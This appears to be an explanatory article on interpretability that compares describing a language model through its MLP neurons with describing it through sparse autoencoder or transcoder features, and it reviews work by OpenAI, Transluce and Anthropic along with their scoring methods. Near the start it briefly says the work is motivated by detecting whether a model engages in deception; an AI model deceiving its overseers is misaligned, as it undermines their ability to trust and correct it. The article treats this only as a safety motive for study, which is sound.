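# Describing a language model by its neurons or by its sparse dictionary features

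## What neurons, dictionary features and descriptions are

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. One of its projects is to describe a whole language model in words by breaking it into parts and writing a sentence or so about each. The parts can be neurons or dictionary features. A model comes with a fixed set of neurons, which make up its MLP layers. Anyone with access to the model can read their values directly, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary features are the units of a second, much wider network trained on the model's internal values. They tend to have one meaning each, but together they only approximate the model.

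The motive is mostly safety. When OpenAI announced an early attempt in 2023, it said, for example, that it might be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether the model uses biased heuristics or engages in deception.

### The residual stream and the gated neuron

A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream, the state of the vector at any point in the stack, as a running sum:

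residual stream after layer i = residual stream after layer i−1 + attention output + MLP output

The MLP expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function to it, and projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one number in the wider vector. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that interpretability researchers often study, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total.

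Older models such as GPT-2 compute a neuron's activation from a single direction in the input. Most current open models use a gated neuron, which compares the input with two. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, write it for Llama as

activation = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

where z is the residual-stream vector entering the MLP and w₁ and w₂ are two vectors that belong to the neuron. The dot product w₁·z is large when z points along w₁. SiLU(x) is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and positive, close to zero when x is large and negative, and slightly below zero in between. So the factor with w₁ opens or closes the neuron, and the factor with w₂ sets its size and sign. If w₁·z = 4 and w₂·z = 3, the activation is about 11.8. Change w₂·z to −3 and it becomes −11.8. Change w₁·z to −4 instead and it is −0.2, which is next to nothing.

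In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) report that the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models they examined all use this form, while Gemma replaces SiLU with a very similar function. They also observe that in many neurons w₁ and w₂ are nearly perpendicular yet seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

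Each neuron has one more vector, d, which never changes with the input. The neuron's contribution to the layer is its activation times d, and the layer's output is the total:

MLP output = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

This is an identity. Apart from a constant vector that some models add, the sum over neurons leaves nothing out. (Some models also normalise the total before it joins the residual stream.)

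Reading the neurons before the projection back down matters because the nonlinear function acts separately on each number in the wide middle part, which makes those individual numbers special. Nothing singles out the individual numbers of the residual stream in that way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that read them, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates, so a description of coordinate 212 would describe an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

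A gated neuron's activation can be negative, so the neuron can either add d to the residual stream or subtract it, and the two cases may need different descriptions. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose most negative activations fall on places in the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound) and whose most positive ones fall on the word "east". Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a geometric reason for describing the two cases separately. Let g = w₁·z and u = w₂·z. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is nearly g, so the activation is nearly g × u, which equals ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]. A strongly positive activation therefore requires z to lie along w₂ + w₁, and a strongly negative one requires it to lie along w₂ − w₁. They find that these directions are roughly perpendicular. A neuron counted as two units, one for each sign, is called a sign-split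 neuron. Splitting every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B this way gives 917,504 units.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour for each concept it responds to.

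The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over several neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose a model has to keep track of whether a text is in French, about baseball, or about tax law, and uses these activations:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
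| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three pairs, plotted as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. A later layer detects a concept by taking the dot product of the current activations with that concept's pair and setting any negative result to zero. For a baseball text, the dot products are −0.5 for French, 1 for baseball and −0.5 for tax law, so only baseball remains. The same method works for the other two concepts, so two neurons can represent all three without error as long as only one is present at a time.

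The concepts interfere when they occur together. A French text about baseball produces the activations 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts read 0.5, half their proper strength. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel to zero and none of them can be detected. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how rare the concepts are. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, about 99% of the tokens with any concept have exactly one. Neuron 1 is also hard to describe on its own, because an activation of −0.5 could mean that the text is about baseball or about tax law.

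Elhage and colleagues observed this behaviour in small networks trained to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, the networks stored more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy case of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron turns on for one concept, the model predicts that concept's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss (the penalty that training minimises)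 of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore still treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and warn that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

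A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a finished model to undo this kind of packing. It takes a vector x of activations from one place in the model, such as the neurons of an MLP layer or the residual stream, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. In the version Bricken and colleagues used:

encoder: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

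decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each row of the matrix W is the input direction of one feature, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A feature is active only when x lies far enough along its input direction. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by a fixed output direction of length one and adds up the results, and x̂ is the resulting reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

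A dictionary of three features would be enough for the two-neuron example, using the rows of the table as both the encoder's and the decoder's directions. When the neurons' values are −0.5 and 0.87, only the baseball feature activates, and the decoder returns those values exactly. For the French baseball text, two features activate at half strength, and the decoder returns only half of the original vector. Each feature now has a simple description, but the reconstruction is not always exact.

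Training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance favors accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, whose weight λ the researcher picks, favors feature activations that are small and mostly zero. Researchers summarize the resulting dictionary with two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one minus that share. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the average vector. Raising λ lowers L0 and raises FVU.

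The penalty also makes the activations of features that should be active too small. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. With any of these methods, a tighter limit on active features still makes reconstruction worse.

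A transcoder differs from an SAE in one respect. An SAE rebuilds the vector it received, whereas a transcoder receives the vector z that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out:

MLP output ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with f computed from z

A transcoder's features stand in for the layer's computation, which makes them useful for tracing circuits, the sets of linked units behind a particular behaviour. The transcoder's sum over features has the same form as the exact sum over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this similarity to compare neurons and features on equal terms, treating an MLP that keeps only its most active neurons on each token as a narrow transcoder.

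### Writing a description and scoring it

Half a million neurons or several million features are too many to label by hand, so language models do it. The procedure is much the same for both kinds of unit. Choi and colleagues' procedure for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a good example.

Choi and colleagues ran the model over chat conversations and web text. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the most positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative. These excerpts are the neuron's exemplars. Another language model, the explainer, received 10 to 20 exemplars with the strongly activating tokens marked and wrote a short description of what they had in common. Because these descriptions vary in quality, the explainer wrote 25 for each exemplar set, and the researchers kept the one that scored best. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague description about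 technical information scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

Those numbers are simulation scores. A third model, the simulator, takes the description and a text as input, without access to the neuron, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Say a neuron's activations on "the red car and green bike" are 0, 9, 0, 0, 3, 0. From the description "colour words", a simulator might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, 0, for a score of 0.85. It picked the right tokens but overestimated the activation on "green". From the description "vehicles", it might predict 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, for a score of −0.43.

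A description's score depends a good deal on the choice of test texts. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 fresh excerpts with very high activations and 5 random ones. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain that this "top-and-random" mix saves money, since simulation is expensive, but acknowledge that it introduces bias. The mix gives little information about a unit's weaker activations. They also object that simulation emphasizes the wrong thing for dictionary features. A given feature is active on less than 0.01% of the relevant texts, so a good description should above all separate those texts from the rest.

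Detection and fuzzing are classification tests that take less compute than the tests they replace. In detection, a language model reads the description and several whole texts, then picks out the texts on which the unit is active. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, describes drawing the active texts from all ten deciles of the unit's activation range and mixing in random texts on which the unit is inactive. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the unit is active on the marked tokens. A description can pass one test and fail the other. For example, suppose a unit is active on the word "the" only in legal documents, and its description is "the word 'the'". The description does well at fuzzing, because the marked tokens fit it, but badly at detection, because nearly every English text contains the word.

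All these scores concern the texts on which a unit is active. Paulo and colleagues add an intervention score for the unit's effect on the model's output. They change the unit's activation while the model generates text and measure how well a description accounts for the resulting change in the text.

### OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2

The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023). The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, and OpenAI published all the descriptions with their scores.

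OpenAI said that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, with a score of at least 0.8, and said most of them were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

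The team had other reservations besides the scores. A neuron may be too complicated for a short description, either because it is polysemantic or because it responds to something people have no word for. The descriptions cover what makes a neuron active but not its effects, so a neuron that is active on full stops might be helping the model produce a capital letter or count sentences. Since a description only records a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

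In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (September 2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues independently tested the descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had itself rated as well explained. They treated each description as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. The predictions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur, and the descriptions missed half of the actual activations. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons had a causal role in how the model handled the concepts in their descriptions.

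### What an exhaustive description demands

A description of a model is exhaustive if every unit on the list has a description and the units together account for what the model does. Having a description for every unit is not worth much by itself. Every neuron in GPT-2 has a one-sentence description, but most of these descriptions predict very little. Bricken and colleagues write that a decomposition is useful only if we can say when each feature is active across varied text and what effect it has on later layers, and if the two answers agree. The features must also explain a significant portion of what the MLP layer does, which the researchers measure by the model's loss.

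An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. But SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so the exact sum in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 terms per layer on every token. Keeping only the largest 50 or so, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, gives an approximation. A dictionary also approximates the output, using a short list of active features. Its FVU measures the remainder, which belongs to no feature and has no description.

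If the units come only from MLP layers, both lists leave out attention, even though the attention blocks add to the same running sum. Researchers can also train SAEs on attention outputs, but Barez and colleagues call these the least studied of the usual places to train them.

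## The case for describing every neuron

Everyone who downloads a model gets the same fixed list of neurons to describe, but researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and chance affects which features it contains. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in more than one run. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, compared with 22,000 in a transcoder with a million features.

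### An exact sum and no training

Because the sum over neurons is exact, a complete account in terms of neurons has no remainder. With an SAE, a behaviour may depend on the part that the reconstruction misses, and tracing that behaviour then leads to what Arora and colleagues call an uninterpretable error term.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measure the same thing with a replacement score, roughly the share of a prompt's influence on the model's answer that passes through the listed units. The full set of neurons scores 1.0. But when the list is limited to 10 to 100 units per token, the transcoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, score higher than the same number of neurons.

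Researchers don't have to train anything to obtain a model's neurons, which matters most when they want to follow the model through training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Arora and colleagues point out that applying a dictionary throughout training takes extra computation. By contrast, neuron 8,883 of layer 31 exists in every checkpoint, and a researcher can collect new exemplars for it at any of them.

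A neuron may not keep its meaning as training continues. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) multiplied one of each neuron's two input vectors in Llama-3.1-8B (w₂ above) by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token probabilities. The token with the highest result, such as "dog" or "California", serves as a rough label for the neuron. Labeling the whole model takes less than ten seconds. More than 75% of the neurons had the same label in the pretrained model and in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. This comparison covers only the last stretch of training and one token per neuron, and up to a quarter of the labels still changed. An old description is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new checkpoint, but someone has to score it again.

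Arora and colleagues also point out that an SAE builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts and how often each one occurs, and that nobody knows whether these assumptions are true. Until researchers understand the real features better, they write, it "seems prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first". They also expect newer architectures to help. Gated neurons may let a model hold more concepts without losing sparsity, and a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, leaving most neurons idle.

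A result from Shabalin and Piotrowski fits this expectation. They looked for single neurons that respond to a particular two-word phrase, and tested whether the phrase appeared in the neuron's top exemplar. In an ordinary model it almost never did, whereas the matching transcoder feature passed the test for 75.6% of phrases. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons passed for 20.1% of phrases, which is better than in the ordinary model but still far below the transcoder.

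### How Transluce described half a million neurons

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, launched in October 2024 to build open tools for examining AI systems. Its first releases included a database by Choi and colleagues that describes every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one description for positive activations and one for negative. To cover the whole model, they needed a simulator and an explainer that took less compute to run than OpenAI's.

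They drew the texts in equal numbers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, and FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They put the standard opening of a Llama chat before each web excerpt so that the model would treat the excerpt as a user's message. They divided the texts into three sets, one to supply the exemplars, one to choose among candidates, and one for the final test.

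OpenAI's simulator worked from a prompt that listed the tokens one by one. Choi and colleagues found this approach too slow for 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, since it needs a large model and a long prompt. They instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the neuron's activation at each token, rather than the next token. For example, given the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines" and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", it learns to output the neuron's actual activations on those tokens, rescaled.

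This training requires accurate descriptions, which did not exist yet. The researchers therefore trained a first simulator on about 2,100 neurons, using descriptions picked at random from the candidates. That simulator ranked the candidates for 2,000 other neurons, and the top-ranked descriptions became the training data for a second simulator, which scored the database. This second simulator is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose neurons it predicts.

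The researchers improved the explainer in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned version then wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron, about 23 million in total, at a total cost of about five cents a neuron. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database entries for 8,000 neurons. It scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but the database still holds GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, which the team could produce faster. Anyone can download the Llama version, Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer*, under an open licence.

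Oddly, the explainer wrote better descriptions when shown one worked example than when shown several, and worse ones when asked to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that extra examples and step-by-step reasoning both make the candidate descriptions more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from. They admit that this does not explain why extra examples hurt even when there is only one candidate.

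### The scores

The main test compared the database's descriptions with a person's. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the highest scorer, one of the researchers, then described 100 random neurons, one activation sign each. The annotator saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could check drafts against the simulator and revise them. The work took six hours, with about three drafts per neuron. The researchers kept the best draft and the best automatic candidate for each neuron and scored both on the third set of texts.

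| Simulator | Automatic | Human | Neurons on which the automatic description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted but not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions much like the automatic ones and might have favoured their style, so the second row uses a simulator without that training. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin (the difference has a p-value of 0.02, against 4 × 10⁻⁹ in the first row). The explainer had 25 attempts against three for people, so it may not be better than a person at any single attempt. It matches a careful human annotator in a tiny fraction of the time, which makes it suitable for a project with 917,504 descriptions to write.

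The same descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, so a simulation score is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it. The rise from OpenAI's average of 0.151 on GPT-2 XL is not a clean measure of progress, because the model, the texts and the simulator had all changed.

Scores also vary a lot within Llama. The average falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two peaks, so those layers contain one group of neurons that the method describes fairly well and another that it describes badly.

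More candidates help, with diminishing returns. Choi and colleagues plotted the average score of the best of k candidates and found that it follows a power law with a ceiling:

average score ≈ S − a/kᵇ

S is the ceiling, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b were one half, quadrupling the number of candidates would halve the distance to the ceiling. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached a score that the original would have needed 150 to reach, and its ceiling was higher. Part of the shortfall is therefore due to the explainer. The curve does not show how much is due to the neurons, which may have no good short description.

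### Why neurons, and the "bible" neurons

Choi and colleagues chose neurons because good descriptions of them were already useful "without the computational overhead of training SAEs". They do not argue that neurons are better units than SAE features. Their method works for any number computed from a model's activations, and they suggest that others apply it to SAE features. They leave open which parts of a model are best for a task such as debugging.

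Transluce has one argument that favours neurons in particular, and it starts from polysemanticity, the usual complaint against them. Transluce built an interface on top of the database that shows which neurons are active on a prompt, groups them by description and lets a user turn them up or down. Using it, the researchers found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with nothing biblical in them. They reason that if superposition is the cause, this misplaced activity may itself be a source of the model's mistakes. An SAE would tend to separate the biblical concept from other concepts that share its neurons, which would make the features easier to read but the mix-up harder to see.

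The label "bible" may simply be incomplete. It comes from the neuron's strongest activations, and the neuron may respond to other things at moderate strength, in which case the model would not be confusing anything. Looking at more exemplars cannot show which explanation is right. That requires changing the activation and seeing whether the mistake goes away.

A user described using neuron descriptions to correct an error in a comment on Transluce's founding letter. Llama had answered that the word "berry" contains no letter r. The interface showed clusters of active neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. This is a single prompt, and the user does not mention checking whether suppressing other neurons would have worked as well. Still, it is the kind of error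 that Choi and colleagues had in mind.

### The limits its makers admit

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions written and scored mostly on top activations do not represent a neuron's full behaviour. They had already found that neurons with a large effect on a particular output were often active well below their maximum, on texts that the description might not cover.

Shabalin and Piotrowski later measured how much difference this makes in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They tested how easily a judge could tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another, for both sign-split neurons and transcoder features. On the strongest activations, the neurons did about as well as the transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole activation range, the neurons did noticeably worse. The database therefore describes neurons in the range where they look most like dictionary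 features, which makes them seem better than they are overall.

The fine-tuned simulator is a second concern. During training it could learn associations between wording and activations that make no sense to people, and then give high scores to descriptions that people cannot use. Neurons with high-scoring automatic descriptions also tended to have high-scoring human ones, which is a good sign, but Choi and colleagues say this does not guarantee that the simulator's predictions match those of human readers. They propose training it on activations that people predict from a description. Early use of the interface also showed them that descriptions need to be narrower, because someone who wants to steer the model has to know which related texts leave a neuron inactive. A score based mostly on top activations hardly tests that.

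They also worried that the best of 25 candidates might score well because it fit quirks of the texts used to choose it. On 100 neurons, scores on new texts differed from the original scores by only 0.04 on average, so this is a minor problem.

A more basic limit is that these descriptions, like OpenAI's, leave out a neuron's effects. They also leave out how the model computes the neuron's response, and even the inputs to that computation can be hard to see from an exemplar. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each earlier token contributed to the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of the same Llama model. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause often lies further back, and marking the token where the neuron is active does not show where.

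### What people have done with the database

The most direct outside use of Transluce's neuron descriptions is an audit by Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They gave the model 54 moral prompts and recorded the neurons that Transluce's interface listed for each. About 5% of these neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The first one had a median position of 3 in the list on trolley problems and 9 on other dilemmas and role-play prompts. The researchers did not check individual descriptions on their prompts or change any activations, so they treat each label as evidence of what a neuron responds to and draw no conclusion about what caused the model's verdicts. They note that a low share of ethics labels would not show that ethics plays a small role, since the moral reasoning may take place in neurons with other labels.

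Transluce's own researchers have used the descriptions to read neuron circuits. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions by hand. Even with the labels, they still needed an expert's judgment to make the circuit readable. ADAG, a later pipeline, automates this step. It groups neurons that play similar roles and gives Transluce's explainer and simulator the input tokens that drove each group, instead of ordinary exemplars. On eight groups from the state-capital task, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.774 on average and human ones 0.779. A second pair of models described each group's effect on the output and scored 0.812, against 0.648 for people. These output descriptions begin to fill a gap that Choi and colleagues left.

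Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to dictionary features, as Choi and colleagues had suggested. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they trained a simulator in the same way, but on descriptions of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects them. They used it to test explainers that receive a feature's direction as input and see no exemplars. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to explain its own features this way, scored 0.451 on features it had not seen in training, slightly above the 0.433 of Neuronpedia's descriptions. These features came from SAEs on the residual stream, and the explainers struggled in early experiments with directions from other parts of the model.

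## The case for describing dictionary features

A better explainer improves the description of a neuron, but researchers who prefer dictionary features think the problem lies in the neurons themselves. In their view, superposition makes neurons respond to mixtures of concepts, and even a perfect description of a mixture is hard to use. They train a dictionary to separate the concepts, then describe the features it finds.

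Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for this view since 2023. In May of that year, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented the company's work on superposition as the foundation for its later goals in interpretability. In October, when Anthropic announced the dictionary work of Bricken and colleagues, it said there were "better units of analysis than individual neurons".

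### Why a perfect label would not be enough

The argument begins with a count. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives it as a chain of inequalities, where ≪ means "is much smaller than":

active concepts ≪ neurons ≪ concepts ≪ possible combinations of active concepts

If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, it cannot give each concept its own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several concepts. In return, the model can represent many more combinations of concepts. A layer with 4,096 concepts, two of them active at a time, can represent about 8.4 million combinations.

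An exact label for the polysemantic neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model would list academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing the neuron active on a token doesn't show which of the four the model has detected, so an observer has to check other neurons, each with its own list. Finding where the model represents Korean is harder still, because Korean may be a small part of what dozens of neurons respond to and the main part of none. Bricken and colleagues recount that Anthropic's researchers also tried to prevent these mixtures through training, but an activation function meant to align concepts with neurons seemed to make some neurons easier to interpret and others harder.

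Separating the concepts afterwards means working out thousands of unknown numbers from a few hundred known ones, which can work only because nearly all the unknowns are zero on any given token. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder, an approximate method that takes little computation, partly because a stronger algorithm might find concepts that the model itself cannot extract from its activations.

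The count shows that some neurons must be mixtures, but not that all of them are. Elhage and colleagues found both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons in the same layer of a toy network. The two-peaked scores that Choi and colleagues found in some of Llama's layers would be consistent with those layers also containing both kinds.

The argument also depends on how models represent things. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, list four assumptions behind it:

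- Activations break down into independent, interpretable parts.
- Each part is a direction, and the distance along it gives the strength of the concept.
- Only a few parts are active at once.
- There are more parts than the activations have dimensions.

Arora and colleagues doubt assumptions of this kind. Zhengfu He and colleagues know of counterexamples but still consider the picture these assumptions give valuable. They trained 256 dictionaries on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, one at each of two widths for four places in each of its 32 layers. Researchers can therefore study this model family through Transluce's neuron descriptions or through the features in these dictionaries.

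### The one-layer comparison of 2023

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary features in a deliberately tiny model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. In a model this shallow, multiplying the direction of a neuron or feature by the output weights shows approximately which next tokens it makes more or less likely. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on eight billion activation vectors from the layer. Before the comparison, they set aside 460 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, about 11%, that never or almost never activated.

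"Towards Monosemanticity" relied more on human judgement than on any metric. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 samples of activations from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which samples came from features and which from neurons. The samples came from 11 equal bands between zero and each unit's maximum, because the team had noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic from their top examples alone. The score, from 0 to 14, combined Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how well it fitted the active tokens and the next tokens that the unit promoted, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis.

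Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In one, Claude described each unit and then predicted its activations from the description, using 60 short excerpts per unit, half of them from across the unit's activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In the other, Claude used the description to judge whether the unit makes a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

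The test on next tokens is the stronger evidence, because an autoencoder learns only from the layer's activations, not from what the model does with them afterwards. If a description of when a feature is active also predicts the feature's effects, that match can't be a product of the dictionary's training.

One feature from this model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 top exemplars of every neuron for Arabic and found only one excerpt. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A researcher who labelled all 512 neurons would have had little reason to suspect that the model represents Arabic script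 separately.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained a similar dictionary on a different one-layer model and reproduced the core results. About 4% of his features were close to a single neuron, another 4% were close to a combination of 2 to 10 neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread more widely.

Features also recurred across models more reliably than neurons did. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from different random starting weights, then trained a dictionary for it. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other copy, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. Neurons are a stable list within one model, but training the model again changed them more than it changed the features. Some of the gap may arise because each feature had eight times as many possible counterparts as each neuron had.

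### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues warned that the nearly linear effects that made their small model convenient to study also made their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. About eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less computation. Because it is a running sum of the layers' outputs, it should also hold in one place a concept that the model has spread over several earlier layers.

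Templeton and colleagues tested whether features in the residual stream each just reflect one earlier neuron, in which case researchers could read the neurons and wouldn't need the dictionary. They took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a neuron is either on or off, and turns on for k equally rare concepts that never occur together, one of which the feature represents. The correlation between the neuron and the feature is then about 1/√k, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a neuron that responds to about eleven concepts. But a low correlation could also mean that the feature is narrower than the neuron. A neuron that responds to cities has a single clear meaning but would still correlate weakly with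 a feature for San Francisco alone. Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of features with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in content, which favours the explanation that the neurons respond to mixtures of concepts.

A neuron can fail to match any feature and still be easy to interpret, so they also compared the two kinds of unit directly:

| Test | Sample | Result |
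|---|---|---|
| Inspection by hand | 50 neurons and 50 features | Neurons "significantly less interpretable", typically active in several unrelated contexts |
| Claude 3 Opus describes the unit, then predicts its activations on new text | 100 neurons and 100 features | Features scored significantly higher |
| Claude 3 Opus rates from 0 to 3 how well the description fits the text on which the unit is active | Random features, and random neurons from the preceding layer | Features significantly more specific |

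Templeton and colleagues plot the scores as distributions and do not give the size of either automated gap in the text. They also don't describe the inspection by hand as blind, whereas Jermyn's ratings were.

The larger problem is that Sonnet's features came from the residual stream, while its neurons came from the earlier MLP layers, which contribute only part of what the residual stream contains. In 2023 both had come from the same MLP layer. Sonnet's features may have scored higher because a dictionary separates concepts that neurons mix together, because the residual stream is easier to describe than an MLP layer, or both. Testing these explanations separately would require a dictionary trained on activations from the same MLP layer as the neurons.

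The same automated pipeline also described both neurons and features, which rules out a difference in effort. But a pipeline that writes one short description suits a unit with one meaning. Choi and colleagues later described neurons better with an improved pipeline, which suggests that part of the neurons' deficit may come from the original pipeline. Features might also have benefited from the improved one, and EleutherAI and others have since run further comparisons.

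### One direction to find, watch or change

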